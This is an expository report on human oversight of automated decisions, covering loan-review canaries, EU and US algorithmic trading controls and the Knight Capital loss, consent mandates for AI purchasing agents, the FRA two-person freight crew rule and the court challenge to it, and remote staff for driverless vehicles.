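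An employer can plant errors to find out whether reviewers are paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls these "canaries" and suggests giving a reviewer who misses one a break, a different task or more training. Suppose a lender mixes 20 false refusals into a loan officer's 1,000 files each month and withdraws them before any letters go out. If she catches 12, her measured catch rate is 60%. The planted files also make errors more common, so she has more reason to keep looking.

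With only 20 planted files, an officer whose true catch rate is 60% would catch fewer than half of them about one month in eight, so the lender shouldn't judge her on one month's result. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, which is difficult when nobody knows what the software's undiscovered mistakes look like. An employer could use the results to discipline staff, and officers who fear this may flag every doubtful file and so overturn more correct decisions. The paper recommends canaries based on earlier research but does not test them on people who oversee agents.

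Regulators can also require developers to design a system around the person who will supervise it. Crootof and colleagues cite American rules for automatic train control, which require designers to keep the operator actively involved for at least thirty minutes at a time, warn her before she needs to act and tell her why the system acted as it did. Designers must also record their assumptions about human performance so that someone can later compare them with actual performance in service. Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that such detailed regulation is costly and may be harder to justify where mistakes do not threaten lives.

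### Approval before an agency uses the system

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, instead of relying on a reviewer to make a doubtful system safe. A government agency would have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and it could not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body had reviewed and approved the justification.

Some uses, such as Green's example of police facial recognition, would be off limits however accurate the software became. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a decision needs a lot of judgment and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little judgment and the algorithm has passed rigorous, open tests, the algorithm could decide mostly or entirely by itself. In mixed cases, people should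 keep deciding unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

An agency that wanted people to oversee the algorithm would also have to show that they can do so effectively. Developers would run quick experiments with members of the public, then test the staff who would use the system, and the agency would keep monitoring those staff after launch. Green found no existing policy that required such tests before deployment. American medical regulations set a partial precedent by requiring makers of certain devices to show through testing that the intended users can operate them effectively.

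Green suggests borrowing existing procedures for the approval stage. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at a public meeting and get the city council's consent. State and federal agencies could publish their plans, invite comments and respond to them, as they already do when they make regulations.

The proposal puts responsibility on the people who choose the system, but its evidence would come from experiments run by the agency, which wants the software, and the developer, which wants to sell it. Public review is meant to correct for this conflict of interest. Green admits that getting the public to take part effectively remains an open problem, and a city council may not have anyone who can find the weaknesses in a validation study.

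A short experiment will also miss effects that take months to appear, such as boredom and loss of skill. Continued monitoring could detect them, but by then the agency may have reorganised its staff around the software. Updates cause a similar problem, because a council that approved one version in March may find a substantially different one in use by June. Reviewing every update would be slow, but without new reviews the approval would soon be out of date.

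The burden of proof is also uneven, because Green would leave doubtful cases to people, who do not have to pass any test. Michigan's unemployment agency was wrong in 44% of the fraud findings that a person had reviewed. An algorithm with half that error rate might still fail a strict test of trustworthiness, leaving claimants with the less accurate human decisions. A fairer procedure would test the existing staff on the same cases as the algorithm.

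Green designed the scheme for public agencies, and a private lender does not answer to a city council. A financial regulator could instead require similar evidence before the lender automated loan refusals. That evidence would cover the quality of decisions, not the number of people making them. If the tests showed that officers added more errors than they removed on small loans, the regulator would have good reason to let the software decide those loans alone, and the lender could then dismiss the officers who had been reviewing them.

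## Human supervision of trading algorithms and AI purchasing agents

A trading algorithm may send a thousand orders in the time a person takes to read one, so nobody can review each order beforehand as a loan officer with enough time can review an application. Financial regulators therefore expect firms to have people who authorise the algorithm, set limits on it, monitor it and stop it when it malfunctions, but they do not ask for a person to approve each trade. AI agents that shop and pay for their users are also hard to supervise, usually because the user is somewhere else rather than because the purchase is fast.

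### From signal to execution

Suppose a fund's software detects that a share has become cheap compared with similar shares. An investment decision algorithm then decides to buy 100,000 of them. One order of that size could push up the price, so an order execution algorithm divides it into perhaps 500 orders for 200 shares each. Traders call the original the "parent" order and the smaller ones "child" orders. The software picks an exchange for each child order and checks the order against the firm's limits, and the exchange matches it with a seller. As confirmations come back, the software counts the shares it has bought and stops at 100,000.

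In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. A trader who spent five seconds approving each one would have needed more than 5,500 hours, nearly three working years. Her approvals would also have achieved little, because the mistake appears only in the total. An order for 200 shares looks normal even when the fund has already bought all the shares it needs.

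### What the rules ask people to do

The detailed EU rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) require a person designated by senior management to authorise each new or substantially changed trading algorithm before a firm starts using it. The firm must also limit the number of securities the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions and the number of exchanges it uses.

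Once the algorithm is running, software enforces most of the limits. It must block orders that are too large or outside a set price range, and prevent the firm from flooding an exchange with messages. Another control disables the system after a strategy has repeated a set number of times, until a designated member of staff switches it back on. The firm must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange, which the regulation calls "kill functionality".

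Whenever a trading firm is sending orders, the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk control team that does not report to that trader must monitor the trading in real time. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event, and regulators and exchanges must be able to reach both the trader and the team at any time.

The regulation is partly a loose staffing requirement. A firm must employ a "sufficient number" of skilled staff, but the regulation sets no ratio of people to algorithms, so one trader could be in charge of fifty algorithms. The firm also decides how strict its limits are, based on its capital and risk tolerance.

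In February 2026, ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, tried to make the limits harder to evade. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) distinguishes a soft block, which warns traders but lets them proceed, from a hard block, which they may not override or avoid by splitting the order. Under the regulation, a firm may still submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, after risk managers have checked it and a designated person has authorised it. People therefore approve only the few individual trades that the software has stopped.

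In the briefing, ESMA also says that the rules apply if software determined the price, timing or quantity of an order, even if a trader approved the order before it was sent. Firms might argue that such approval exempts them, and the argument has some support in EU law, which defines algorithmic trading as involving "limited or no human intervention". Under ESMA's reading, a trading firm gains nothing from a nominal reviewer, though one might help a lender avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. The briefing is not binding, but drafters of other review requirements could usefully copy this approach. They may need to, because AI trading does not currently count as high-risk under the AI Act, so that law's article on human oversight does not apply to it.

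The American market access rule dates from November 2010 and covers brokers with direct access to the exchanges. A broker must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look mistaken or duplicated. It must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule, but nobody has to sign off on individual trades.

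### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, and the market access rule already applied to it on 1 August 2012. The fullest account of that morning is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the American securities regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

Knight was adding a program for a new New York Stock Exchange service to its order router. From 27 July, a technician copied the program onto the router's eight servers in stages but missed one, and no second person checked the work. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the step that counted completed shares and had not retested Power Peg. As a result, Power Peg, if activated, would keep sending child orders after it had filled the parent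 order. The new program used the same on-off flag that had once activated Power Peg.

Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails gave staff a warning and enough time to act on it, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

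When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth began sending child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router. Senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in the "33 Account", where Knight temporarily held trades it could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The monitoring screen neither displayed the limit nor raised an alarm, so staff had to know the limit already. The screen also lagged in heavy trading and gave inaccurate reports. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

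The order gives no clock times for what followed. Technology staff looked for the fault while the router continued to trade. At one point they removed the new program from the seven servers that had it, an understandable guess since the program was the most recent change. This made the problem worse because new orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

By the time Knight stopped the router, it had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It eventually lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million a minute of trading. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the volume, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

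### Why the people on duty did not prevent the loss

Knight accumulated about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions in 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million a second. If the positions built up evenly in the 33 Account, they passed its $2 million limit within the first second. Human reviewers lose concentration when errors are rare, but even a perfectly attentive one would have been too late to enforce this limit, so software has to enforce limits on trading at that speed.

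Staff could still have made the loss much smaller. If the unwanted positions built up at an even rate, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have left Knight with about $740 million of them, a ninth of the actual figure. But Knight had given its technology staff no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The router handled at least 1% of all trading in listed American shares, and an employee who shut it down over a false alarm would have had to justify stopping that trading. Under a written rule, such as disconnecting when an account exceeds ten times its limit, she would not have had to make that decision herself.

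A second person would have been most useful before the market opened, when no one had to work at the market's speed. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the episode, as could a procedure for reading the error emails or a retest of the old code in 2005.

The chief executive's certification did not help. In March 2012 he certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls did comply. Neither he nor the eight senior employees who had signed similar statements for him noticed the difference. The reviews behind the certificate had never covered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault without asking whether other faults could cause mistaken orders.

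Knight paid $12 million, a small fraction of its trading loss, to settle what the SEC (2013) describes as the first enforcement action under the market access rule. Trading firms usually lose money when they make a wrong trade, whereas an insurer saves money when it wrongly refuses a claim. Trading firms therefore have a strong reason of their own to maintain good controls, but that reason was not enough in Knight's case.

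The EU's controls on repeated executions and excessive messages directly address this kind of failure. The kill function would have helped Knight less, because it cancels only unfilled orders, and Knight's problem was the 4 million that were filled. The EU regulation separately requires firms to be able to shut down the algorithm itself.

Britain kept the EU regulation after Brexit, and its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined how ten trading firms were applying it. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten. Human oversight was weaker. Some compliance staff understood the algorithms too poorly to challenge the traders, some firms had not clearly assigned responsibility for each control, and in some cases a few employees had to investigate a large volume of alerts about possible market abuse.

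Firms must retest an algorithm after a material change. ESMA is also concerned that when an algorithm learns, many small recalibrations can add up to a material change without anyone noticing.

### What authentication requires of a shopper

An AI purchasing agent is a program that chooses goods or services and pays for them on its user's behalf. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, an article by the law firm Ashfords, gives the examples of paying every supplier invoice that matches an approved order and booking the cheapest journey that meets a traveller's preferences. The user states in advance what she wants and may never see the individual payment.

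Payment law in the EU and UK assumes that she does. When a customer initiates an electronic payment, her bank or other payment provider must normally apply "strong customer authentication". Pinsent Masons, another law firm, explains that this requires at least two of three independent elements: something the customer knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint. The check is meant to establish that she is the account holder and that she consents to the payment.

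According to Ashurst, the requirement also applies when an AI agent initiates a payment for someone or sets up a mandate that lets a merchant take payments later. If the customer has to authenticate every purchase, the agent can do little more than fill her basket. If she gives the agent her password and access to her phone's security codes, it could perhaps pass the check without her, but passing it would not show that she had consented. Pinsent Masons considers the current rules poorly suited to agents that make many purchases for one person, and expects new rules on consent.

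### Recording consent in advance

Payment and technology firms have designed ways to record consent before a purchase. One is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard announced by Google Cloud. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has two modes. In "human present" mode, the user sees the final basket and price and signs them. In "human not present" mode, the user signs a set of constraints, and the agent later signs the purchase.

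Worldline's *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, a guide from a payment company, describes a customer who wants a limited-edition pair of sneakers as soon as they go on sale next Tuesday, provided that they cost less than €250. In the protocol's current version, her purchase would go roughly as follows:

1. The agent drafts a mandate with the shop, the product and the maximum price. The customer reads it on a screen that no language model may control, and signs it.
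2. On Tuesday the shop sends the agent a signed statement of the basket and price. The agent signs the purchase with its own digital key, which the customer's mandate names.
3. The shop checks that the basket meets her constraints, and the company that holds her card details checks the payment. Both must use conventional software for this, because a language model could make a mistake or be deceived.
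4. The shop and the payment processor issue signed receipts, which anyone can later compare with the mandate.

The mandate should expire as soon as practical. The agent may not present another until it receives a rejection for the first, which prevents it from making several purchases on one permission.

If the sneakers cost €260, the shop should refuse the sale. If they cost €240 but the agent orders a size that is wrong and that the mandate does not mention, every check succeeds. The records prove that the customer authorised the purchase, but not that she wanted it. The checks can test only what is in the mandate. The agent drafts the mandate, and AP2 does not specify how. A customer who signs it after a quick glance has approved the agent's interpretation of her request, including anything the agent left out.

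### Who is bound by the purchase

In the EU and UK, a customer can generally reclaim a payment she did not authorise. But if an agent buys her sneakers in the wrong size, her bank could argue that she authorised the payment by signing the mandate. Ashurst says it is unclear who is liable if an agent exceeds its mandate or misinterprets its instructions, and expects more refund claims and disputed card payments in the near term. AP2 provides evidence for such disputes but does not cover how to resolve them.

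British authorities have so far mostly asked questions. In December 2025 the FCA warned that banks' rush to adopt agents creates new risks for retail customers, Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported. NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were then preparing customer trials. By March 2026 the FCA was prepared to consider new or changed regulation for agents' payments, according to Payment Expert (2026). HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), which opened in July, asks whether the existing concepts of authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments still work when an agent pays, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

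Guidance on the British government's website, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, makes a business responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A shop is therefore responsible if its agent misleads a customer.

The rule that makes an employer answer for its staff fits consumers and their purchasing agents less well, because an employer selects, trains and supervises its staff, while a consumer downloads an app whose workings she cannot inspect. The agent cannot compensate anyone because it owns nothing, and some proposals for an AI-driven economy would bar AI from owning assets. Compensation must therefore come from the customer, her bank, the shop or the company that supplies the agent. The supplier is best placed to prevent a misread instruction, and the shop or card company to catch a purchase above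 the price in the customer's signed mandate. A sensible rule would make each party pay for the mistakes it could most easily have prevented, and leave the customer responsible for those she could have seen in the mandate.

Freshfields (2026) points out that payment providers must also decide whether to accept agents, and how to verify that an agent is legitimate and is following its user's instructions. According to Pinsent Masons, eBay has restricted some AI agents, while the payment company Worldpay has changed how it handles fraud and disputed payments to accommodate them.

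### What a limit can replace

A limit set in advance preserves much of the human responsibility, because somebody chose the figure and a record shows who. It also caps the damage. If a customer lets an agent spend €80 a week on groceries and checks her bank statement once a month, she can lose at most about €350 before she notices. The cap depends on both the figure and how often she checks, and it holds only if software enforces it, which was not the case for the limit on Knight's account.

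Limits cannot replace judgment about the individual transaction. If the customer who signed the sneaker mandate loses her job on Monday, the agent will still buy the shoes on Tuesday. She would probably have closed the page if she had been at the checkout herself. Losing that judgment matters little in share trading, since a trader can learn almost nothing from a single child order. It matters more for purchases that are large, infrequent or hard to return, where asking the buyer again takes a few seconds and could save her a lot of money.

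Limits also do little for employment. Suppose a company receives 1,000 supplier invoices a day and a clerk can check 60. It needs 17 clerks to approve them all. If 700 of the invoices are for less than €1,000 and an agent may pay those without approval, five clerks can check the rest. If the company then raises the limit to €20,000 and only ten invoices a day exceed it, one clerk can check those and spend most of the day on other work. A manager still sets the limit and answers for the payments, but unless a law or contract fixes the figure, she can eliminate the other clerks' work by changing one software setting.

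## Two-person crews on American freight trains

Since June 2024, a federal rule has required American freight trains to have two-person crews by default. A railroad may run a train with one person if it shows that this is at least as safe. In August 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the rule against a challenge by six railroads and two trade associations. The Trump administration defended the rule while cutting regulation elsewhere.

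### From five people to two

According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), train crews shrank from around five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, as new technology let railroads use fewer people. Most trains now have a locomotive engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who leads the crew, keeps track of the cars that make up the train, talks to dispatchers and deals with anything unusual, such as a mechanical fault. Some freight trains are now nearly three miles long, so reaching a faulty car can mean a long walk.

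Some states required bigger crews under "full crew" laws. From 1907, Arkansas required an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen on many freight trains. The Supreme Court upheld the state's crew laws as late as 1968, leaving the legislature to weigh their safety benefits against their cost. Such laws did not stop crews from shrinking nationally. FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA's actions on train crew size* reported that by 2019 California, Washington and Nevada were seeking to require two people. There was no federal minimum, and railroads and unions bargained over crew sizes under the Railway Labor Act of 1926.

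### Lac-Mégantic and eleven years of rulemaking

In July 2013 a crude oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Explosions and fires killed 47 people and forced 2,000 to leave the area. A month later the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety in the United States, asked an advisory committee whether crew size affects safety. While the committee was working, another crude oil train hit a derailed grain train at Casselton, North Dakota. One train had a crew of two and the other a crew of three, and crew members helped keep the fire from getting out of control. The committee's working group could not agree on a recommendation.

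Neither accident shows how many people a train needs. Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew had contributed to the Lac-Mégantic disaster, and the FRA later attributed the disaster to the crew member's failure to follow rules. The FRA also came to think that one person with a well-planned emergency procedure could have managed the response at Casselton.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a two-person rule in 2016, citing accidents and six research reports, but admitted that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe than larger ones. In 2019, during Trump's first term, it withdrew the proposal because accident data did not establish that one-person crews were less safe. It also feared that a crew rule would hold back automation. Ron Batory, who then ran the agency, relied partly on a study by the consulting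 firm Oliver Wyman that found no concrete evidence in favour of two-person crews, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA's two-person rail crew rule*. The Association of American Railroads, which represents the major freight railroads, had commissioned the study.

The FRA also declared that its withdrawal overrode state laws on crew size. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, struck down the order. The agency had proposed a national minimum of two crew members, then barred states from requiring more than one, without giving the public a proper chance to comment. The judges held that missing data could not justify overriding state safety laws, but they did not tell the FRA to adopt a two-person rule.

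The agency tried again in 2022, under President Biden. Public attention to rail safety grew after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, according to Reuters' *Les compagnies ferroviaires américaines de fret voient leur recours rejeté*. The FRA received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5% of them in favour, and issued the final rule in April 2024.

### How a railroad can run with one person

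By default, a freight train must have at least two crew members on board, though apparently they don't both have to ride in the controlling cab. A railroad that wants to use one person can do so in one of two ways, depending on its size and cargo.

| Railroad | Cargo | Route to a one-person crew |
|---|---|---|
| Small or regional, with a one-person operation at least two years old when the rule took effect | What that operation already carried, including hazardous materials | Notice |
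| Small or regional, starting a new operation | No hazardous materials | Notice |
| Small or regional, starting to carry hazardous materials with one person | Hazardous materials | Special approval |
| Large | Any | Special approval |

A railroad on the notice route informs the FRA but does not have to wait for permission. It must adopt operating rules on accidents and radio communication, and fit the locomotive with an alerter. The alerter sounds an alarm if the engineer does nothing for a set time, and stops the train if she still does not respond.

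Special approval takes far more work. The railroad's petition must cover 15 topics, including the route, the maximum speed, the number of cars and the hours the lone crew member will work. It must also include a risk assessment that identifies what could go wrong without a second person and how the railroad would compensate. The FRA publishes the petition, takes public comments for 60 days and normally decides within 120 days of receiving it. The agency grants the petition, possibly with conditions, if the operation would be "as safe or safer" than one with two people. The railroad must then report its safety data every year.

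The 2022 draft would have banned one-person crews from carrying hazardous materials. The FRA would have approved other petitions if they were "consistent with railroad safety". It replaced that standard to give railroads a clearer baseline.

### The Eleventh Circuit's decision

The railroads and their associations challenged the rule in several appeals courts, and a judicial panel randomly assigned all the cases to the Eleventh Circuit. On 11 August 2026, the court ruled two to one for the FRA.

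By statute, the government issues rail safety regulations "as necessary". The larger railroads argued that the FRA may therefore adopt a rule only if it is essential to safety, and that the agency could not show this without better evidence. The majority read the phrase as letting the agency choose when to act, because without it the statute would require the government to regulate every area of railroad safety. On this reading, a rule needs only a reasonable connection to safety.

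The railroads also objected that the FRA had no data showing one-person crews to be less safe. The majority replied that an agency may rely on research, public comments and its own expert judgment, especially when accidents are rare but can be catastrophic. The railroads had also raised this general objection too late, in their reply brief. The court found that the FRA had explained its view reasonably, under a standard of review it called "exceedingly deferential", but did not itself find that two people are safer than one.

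Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented. An agency that contradicts its earlier findings must explain why, and she thought the FRA had not. It relied on the same six reports it had found insufficient in 2019. It also cited longer trains and uncertain new technology as recent developments, but its evidence on train length covered 2008 to 2017 and its evidence on technology came from a 2009 report. The majority answered that there was no earlier policy to depart from, because the Ninth Circuit had struck down the 2019 order. That answer is weak, because the FRA itself had described the new rule as a change of position. But the majority also held that the agency's explanation would have been adequate even if the rule had departed from an earlier policy.

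The court also rejected the smaller railroads' objection that the rule requires alerters even on one-person trains that never exceed 25 miles an hour, which earlier regulations had exempted. The majority thought the reason for the requirement was obvious, because nobody else would be on board to stop the train if the engineer collapsed. The larger railroads' claim that the FRA had missed a twelve-month deadline failed too. Their own association had taken the opposite position in an earlier case, asking the court to keep a rule issued late.

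In September 2026, industry groups asked all the judges of the Eleventh Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision expands agencies' power and conflicts with Supreme Court precedent (Curley, 2026). No ruling on the request had been reported by early December. The rule remains in force in the meantime.

### What a second crew member costs

The FRA estimated that its 2024 rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for alerters, risk assessments, reports and other compliance work. Its highest estimate for the 2016 proposal had been $27.7 million. The 2024 estimate excludes wages for second crew members. The agency reasoned that railroads with two-person crews already pay those wages, and that a railroad can avoid them by getting approval for one-person crews.

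The railroads consider lost labour savings the largest cost. *Railroads Ask 11th Circ. To Void New Train Crew Size Rule* (Chiem, 2024) reports their warning that labour costs would surge. But they gave the court no usable figure. Union Pacific and the Association of American Railroads had only restated estimates for the 2016 proposal, which would have permanently banned one-person crews from some hazardous trains, so the majority gave those estimates no weight. It also noted that second crew members accounted for only about $2 million of the FRA's own 2016 estimate, so omitting them did not explain most of the fall to $6.6 million.

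Suppose a railroad runs 200 trains a day and pays $450 in wages and benefits for each conductor's shift, or about $33 million a year. It wants to replace the 200 conductors on duty each day with 40 workers who drive between trains in trucks and deal with faults. If those workers cost the same per shift, the railroad would save about $26 million a year. A 120-day wait for approval would cost it about $8.6 million in lost savings, more than the FRA's ten-year estimate for the whole industry.

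Branch made the same point without figures, arguing that even a railroad that eventually gets approval must keep paying two people while it waits. The FRA also conceded at the hearing that it expected most railroads to keep using two-person crews. The wages are therefore hard to dismiss as an avoidable cost, and Branch's criticism of the estimate is stronger than the majority's defence of it.

The savings a railroad loses under the rule go to its conductors as wages. If railroads can easily get approval for smaller crews, the rule costs them little and protects few jobs. The harder approval is to get, the more jobs the rule protects, and the cost to railroads is roughly what those jobs pay minus what the substitutes would have cost. The FRA's estimate could be right if railroads had no plans to cut crews, but then their years of opposition to the rule are hard to explain.

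### Whether two people are safer than one

The best evidence for the second crew member is that existing equipment cannot perform some of the necessary tasks. Positive Train Control, which much of the industry recently had to install, can stop a train before it collides, derails from excessive speed or enters a work zone. The FRA identified eight of the conductor's safety functions that the system does not cover. It also noted that the system sometimes fails and that only a second person can effectively do certain jobs, such as securing a train with hand brakes.

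Railway workers gave the agency many first-hand accounts. One former engineer said he sounded his horn and bell at a young child on the track, without effect. His conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and gave the child a visual warning, which the engineer believed saved the child's life. Others described conductors helping to clear crossings blocked by stopped trains, in one case for an ambulance.

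These accounts show that a second person sometimes prevents harm, but not how often. People with a rescue to describe are more likely to write to a regulator, and nobody writes in about the thousands of uneventful one-person trips. The conductor might also occasionally distract the engineer, though the railroads produced no evidence that two-person crews make trains less safe.

The accident statistics give the FRA less support. The agency cited a rise of more than 40% in the rate of accidents caused by human error between 2013 and 2022 as a reason for caution. But most freight trains, including all main-line trains of the large railroads, already had two people on board, so the increase does not show that one person would make more mistakes than two.

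The railroads' reliance on the safe record of existing one-person trains has a similar weakness. Suppose a serious accident happens once in a million trips with two-person crews and twice in a million with one-person crews. A small railroad that runs five one-person trains a day makes about 18,000 trips in ten years. Even at the doubled risk, its chance of having a serious accident in that time is only about 4%, so a regulator could learn almost nothing about the risk from ten years without one.

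The same arithmetic weakens the safety case for one of the rule's exceptions. The FRA lets small railroads keep one-person operations that were at least two years old, and considers two years a reasonable length for a safety record. The railroad in the example would have a more than 99% chance of going two years without a serious accident, whether or not a second crew member made its trains safer. The exception makes sense as a concession to companies that had already reorganised their work, but two years of data cannot rule out a rare disaster.

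Better accident records would help. In 2016 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended that the FRA's accident form include the number of crew members in the controlling cab, since it recorded only how many were on the train. The railroads thought the FRA should have collected this information before regulating, but with so few one-person trains, the agency might have needed decades to reach a firm answer.

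With nearly the same evidence, the FRA declined to act in 2019 because nobody had shown that one-person crews were less safe, then acted in 2024 because nobody had shown that they were as safe. The 2024 approach is reasonable for a three-mile train carrying explosive or poisonous cargo, where a wrong guess could destroy part of a town. It is harder to defend for a short, slow train of gravel, though the rule lets small railroads run such trains with one person after giving notice.

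### How the equivalence clause limits the protection

Under the equivalence clause, a conductor keeps her place on the train only as long as the railroad cannot match her contribution to safety. The hypothetical railroad with 200 trains would list everything its conductors do that affects safety, from setting hand brakes to noticing a missed signal. For each task, it would estimate the risk with a conductor on board and with a substitute, such as a sensor, an alerter or one of the 40 workers in trucks. If the FRA agreed that the one-person trains would be at least as safe, it would grant the petition, and the railroad would cut 160 conductor shifts a day. The conductors' lost income would not be a reason to refuse, because the test concerns only safety.

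The words "as safe or safer" do not settle which two-person train the FRA should use for comparison, and the choice may determine whether a railroad can meet the standard. The railroad would want to compare one person and its new sensors with today's two-person train. Good enough automation will eventually make up for the missing conductor in that comparison. A union would reply that a two-person train could have the new sensors too. Two people would then remain safer as long as the conductor was useful now and then, so the railroad might never meet the standard.

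The railroads told the court that the test was "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice". Luczak, in *USDOT Calls on Appeals Court to Reject Petitions*, quotes a similar view from the editor-in-chief of the trade magazine *Railway Age*. The majority called the railroads' suspicions speculation, and only decisions on actual petitions could show whether the test can be met. But a large railroad cannot build up a record of one-person trains on its main lines until the FRA approves them, so it would have to argue from simulations and from the experience of smaller railroads. Once the agency approves a first petition, the annual reports will provide some of the missing data and make later petitions easier to support.

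The protection also depends on who runs the FRA. The agency can request more information, attach conditions or find a risk assessment inadequate, so under the same rule a sceptical administrator could refuse petitions for years and a sympathetic one could approve them quickly. States may be unable to require two-person crews themselves, because the FRA expects its rule to override state laws on crew size. If it does, California, for example, could no longer insist on two people once the agency had approved one.

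A rule that lets railroads seek approval for smaller crews can delay job losses but cannot prevent them. The delay may still let a 58-year-old conductor reach retirement or give a 30-year-old time to retrain. But if one person became just as safe as two, keeping the second on board would need another justification, such as the value of the jobs themselves. Dockworkers have openly sought to protect their jobs through contracts that restrict automation.

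### Why a deregulating administration defended the rule

The Biden administration wrote the rule and first defended it in court. In September 2024 its lawyers told the court that the railroads had misread the requirement and exaggerated its cost (Law360, *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration, et al*). The Trump administration could have dropped the defence after it took office in January 2025, but the government and the railroads were still arguing the case in July 2026 (Chiem, 2026, *Railroads, Feds Spar Over Train Crew Size Rule In 11th Circ*).

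The same Department of Transportation has been loosening other safety rules. It has proposed that school buses and trucks carrying hazardous cargo no longer have to stop at more than 70,000 rail crossings with lights, bells or gates unless the warning system is active. NPR's *School buses, hazmats, would no longer have to stop at many railroad crossings* (2026) reports that the department cited Trump's 2025 order on deregulation. There were no crashes between trains and school buses from 2016 to 2024, which some opponents of the proposal take as evidence that the stopping rule works. The proposal would replace a driver's routine check with an automatic signal, much as a railroad might want to replace a conductor with automated equipment.

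Legislators have written to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) asking it to keep its certification rules for dispatchers and signal workers (Progressive Railroading, *Legislators ask FRA not to rescind dispatch, signaling certification requirements*). The World Socialist Web Site, a partisan outlet, reports that the railroad CSX plans fewer human track inspections after the government granted a waiver, and accuses the railroads of using automated inspection to cut jobs (*US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver*, 2026).

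The engineers' union, BLET, gives the Trump administration "full credit" for defending the crew rule and attributes the defence to the administration's commitment to two-person crews. The administration may also have wanted to protect its power to regulate. If the court had accepted the railroads' reading of "as necessary", every later FRA regulation under that power would have been easier to challenge. The railroads suggested in court that the rule itself was meant to please a political constituency, but the majority found only "speculation and innuendo" behind the claim.

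The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* is more critical of the rule. The group, which supported the railroads in court, says that the Biden administration issued the rule "under the guise of safety" although Congress had declined to set a minimum crew size. It also expects the rule to discourage technology that would make trains safer. The equivalence clause partly answers this objection, because a railroad that proves its technology safe can still save on wages. But railroads have less reason to invest in the technology when approval is uncertain, particularly if they also expect driverless trucks to undercut them.

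BLET thinks the rule does not go far enough. It wants Congress to require a certified engineer and a certified conductor on each train, since a rule that sets only the number of crew members does not protect either profession's work. A statute would also be harder to repeal than the rule, because repeal would take an act of Congress rather than a rulemaking by the FRA. But if Congress copied the equivalence clause into the statute, a railroad could still remove the certified conductor by proving that the engineer working alone was as safe.

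## Human drivers in driverless trucks and taxis

Legislators are still debating whether self-driving trucks and taxis need anyone on board, whereas the federal crew rule for freight trains concerns a second person. These vehicles use Level 4 automation, in which the system does all the driving under specified conditions, such as certain roads and weather, and can stop safely without human help. Unions have sought laws to keep a person on board in California, Nevada and Boston. Governor Newsom vetoed two California bills, the Nevada bill failed in the state assembly, and the Boston measure was still a proposal in late 2025.

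### Operators in the cab and assistants at a desk

While the system drives, a human safety operator sits behind the wheel, ready to brake or steer if it makes a mistake. The operator may have only a second or two to act and, like other people who supervise reliable machines, may have stopped paying close attention. Each vehicle on the road needs its own operator.

California recognises two kinds of remote staff who can help a vehicle without an operator. Remote drivers steer and brake from a distance. Remote assistants do not drive, so they cannot stop a truck that is about to hit something, but they can help in other ways, such as confirming that a stuck truck may pass a stalled car. Remote drivers need a dedicated permit, while assistants need only a valid driver's licence and training, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing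 and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

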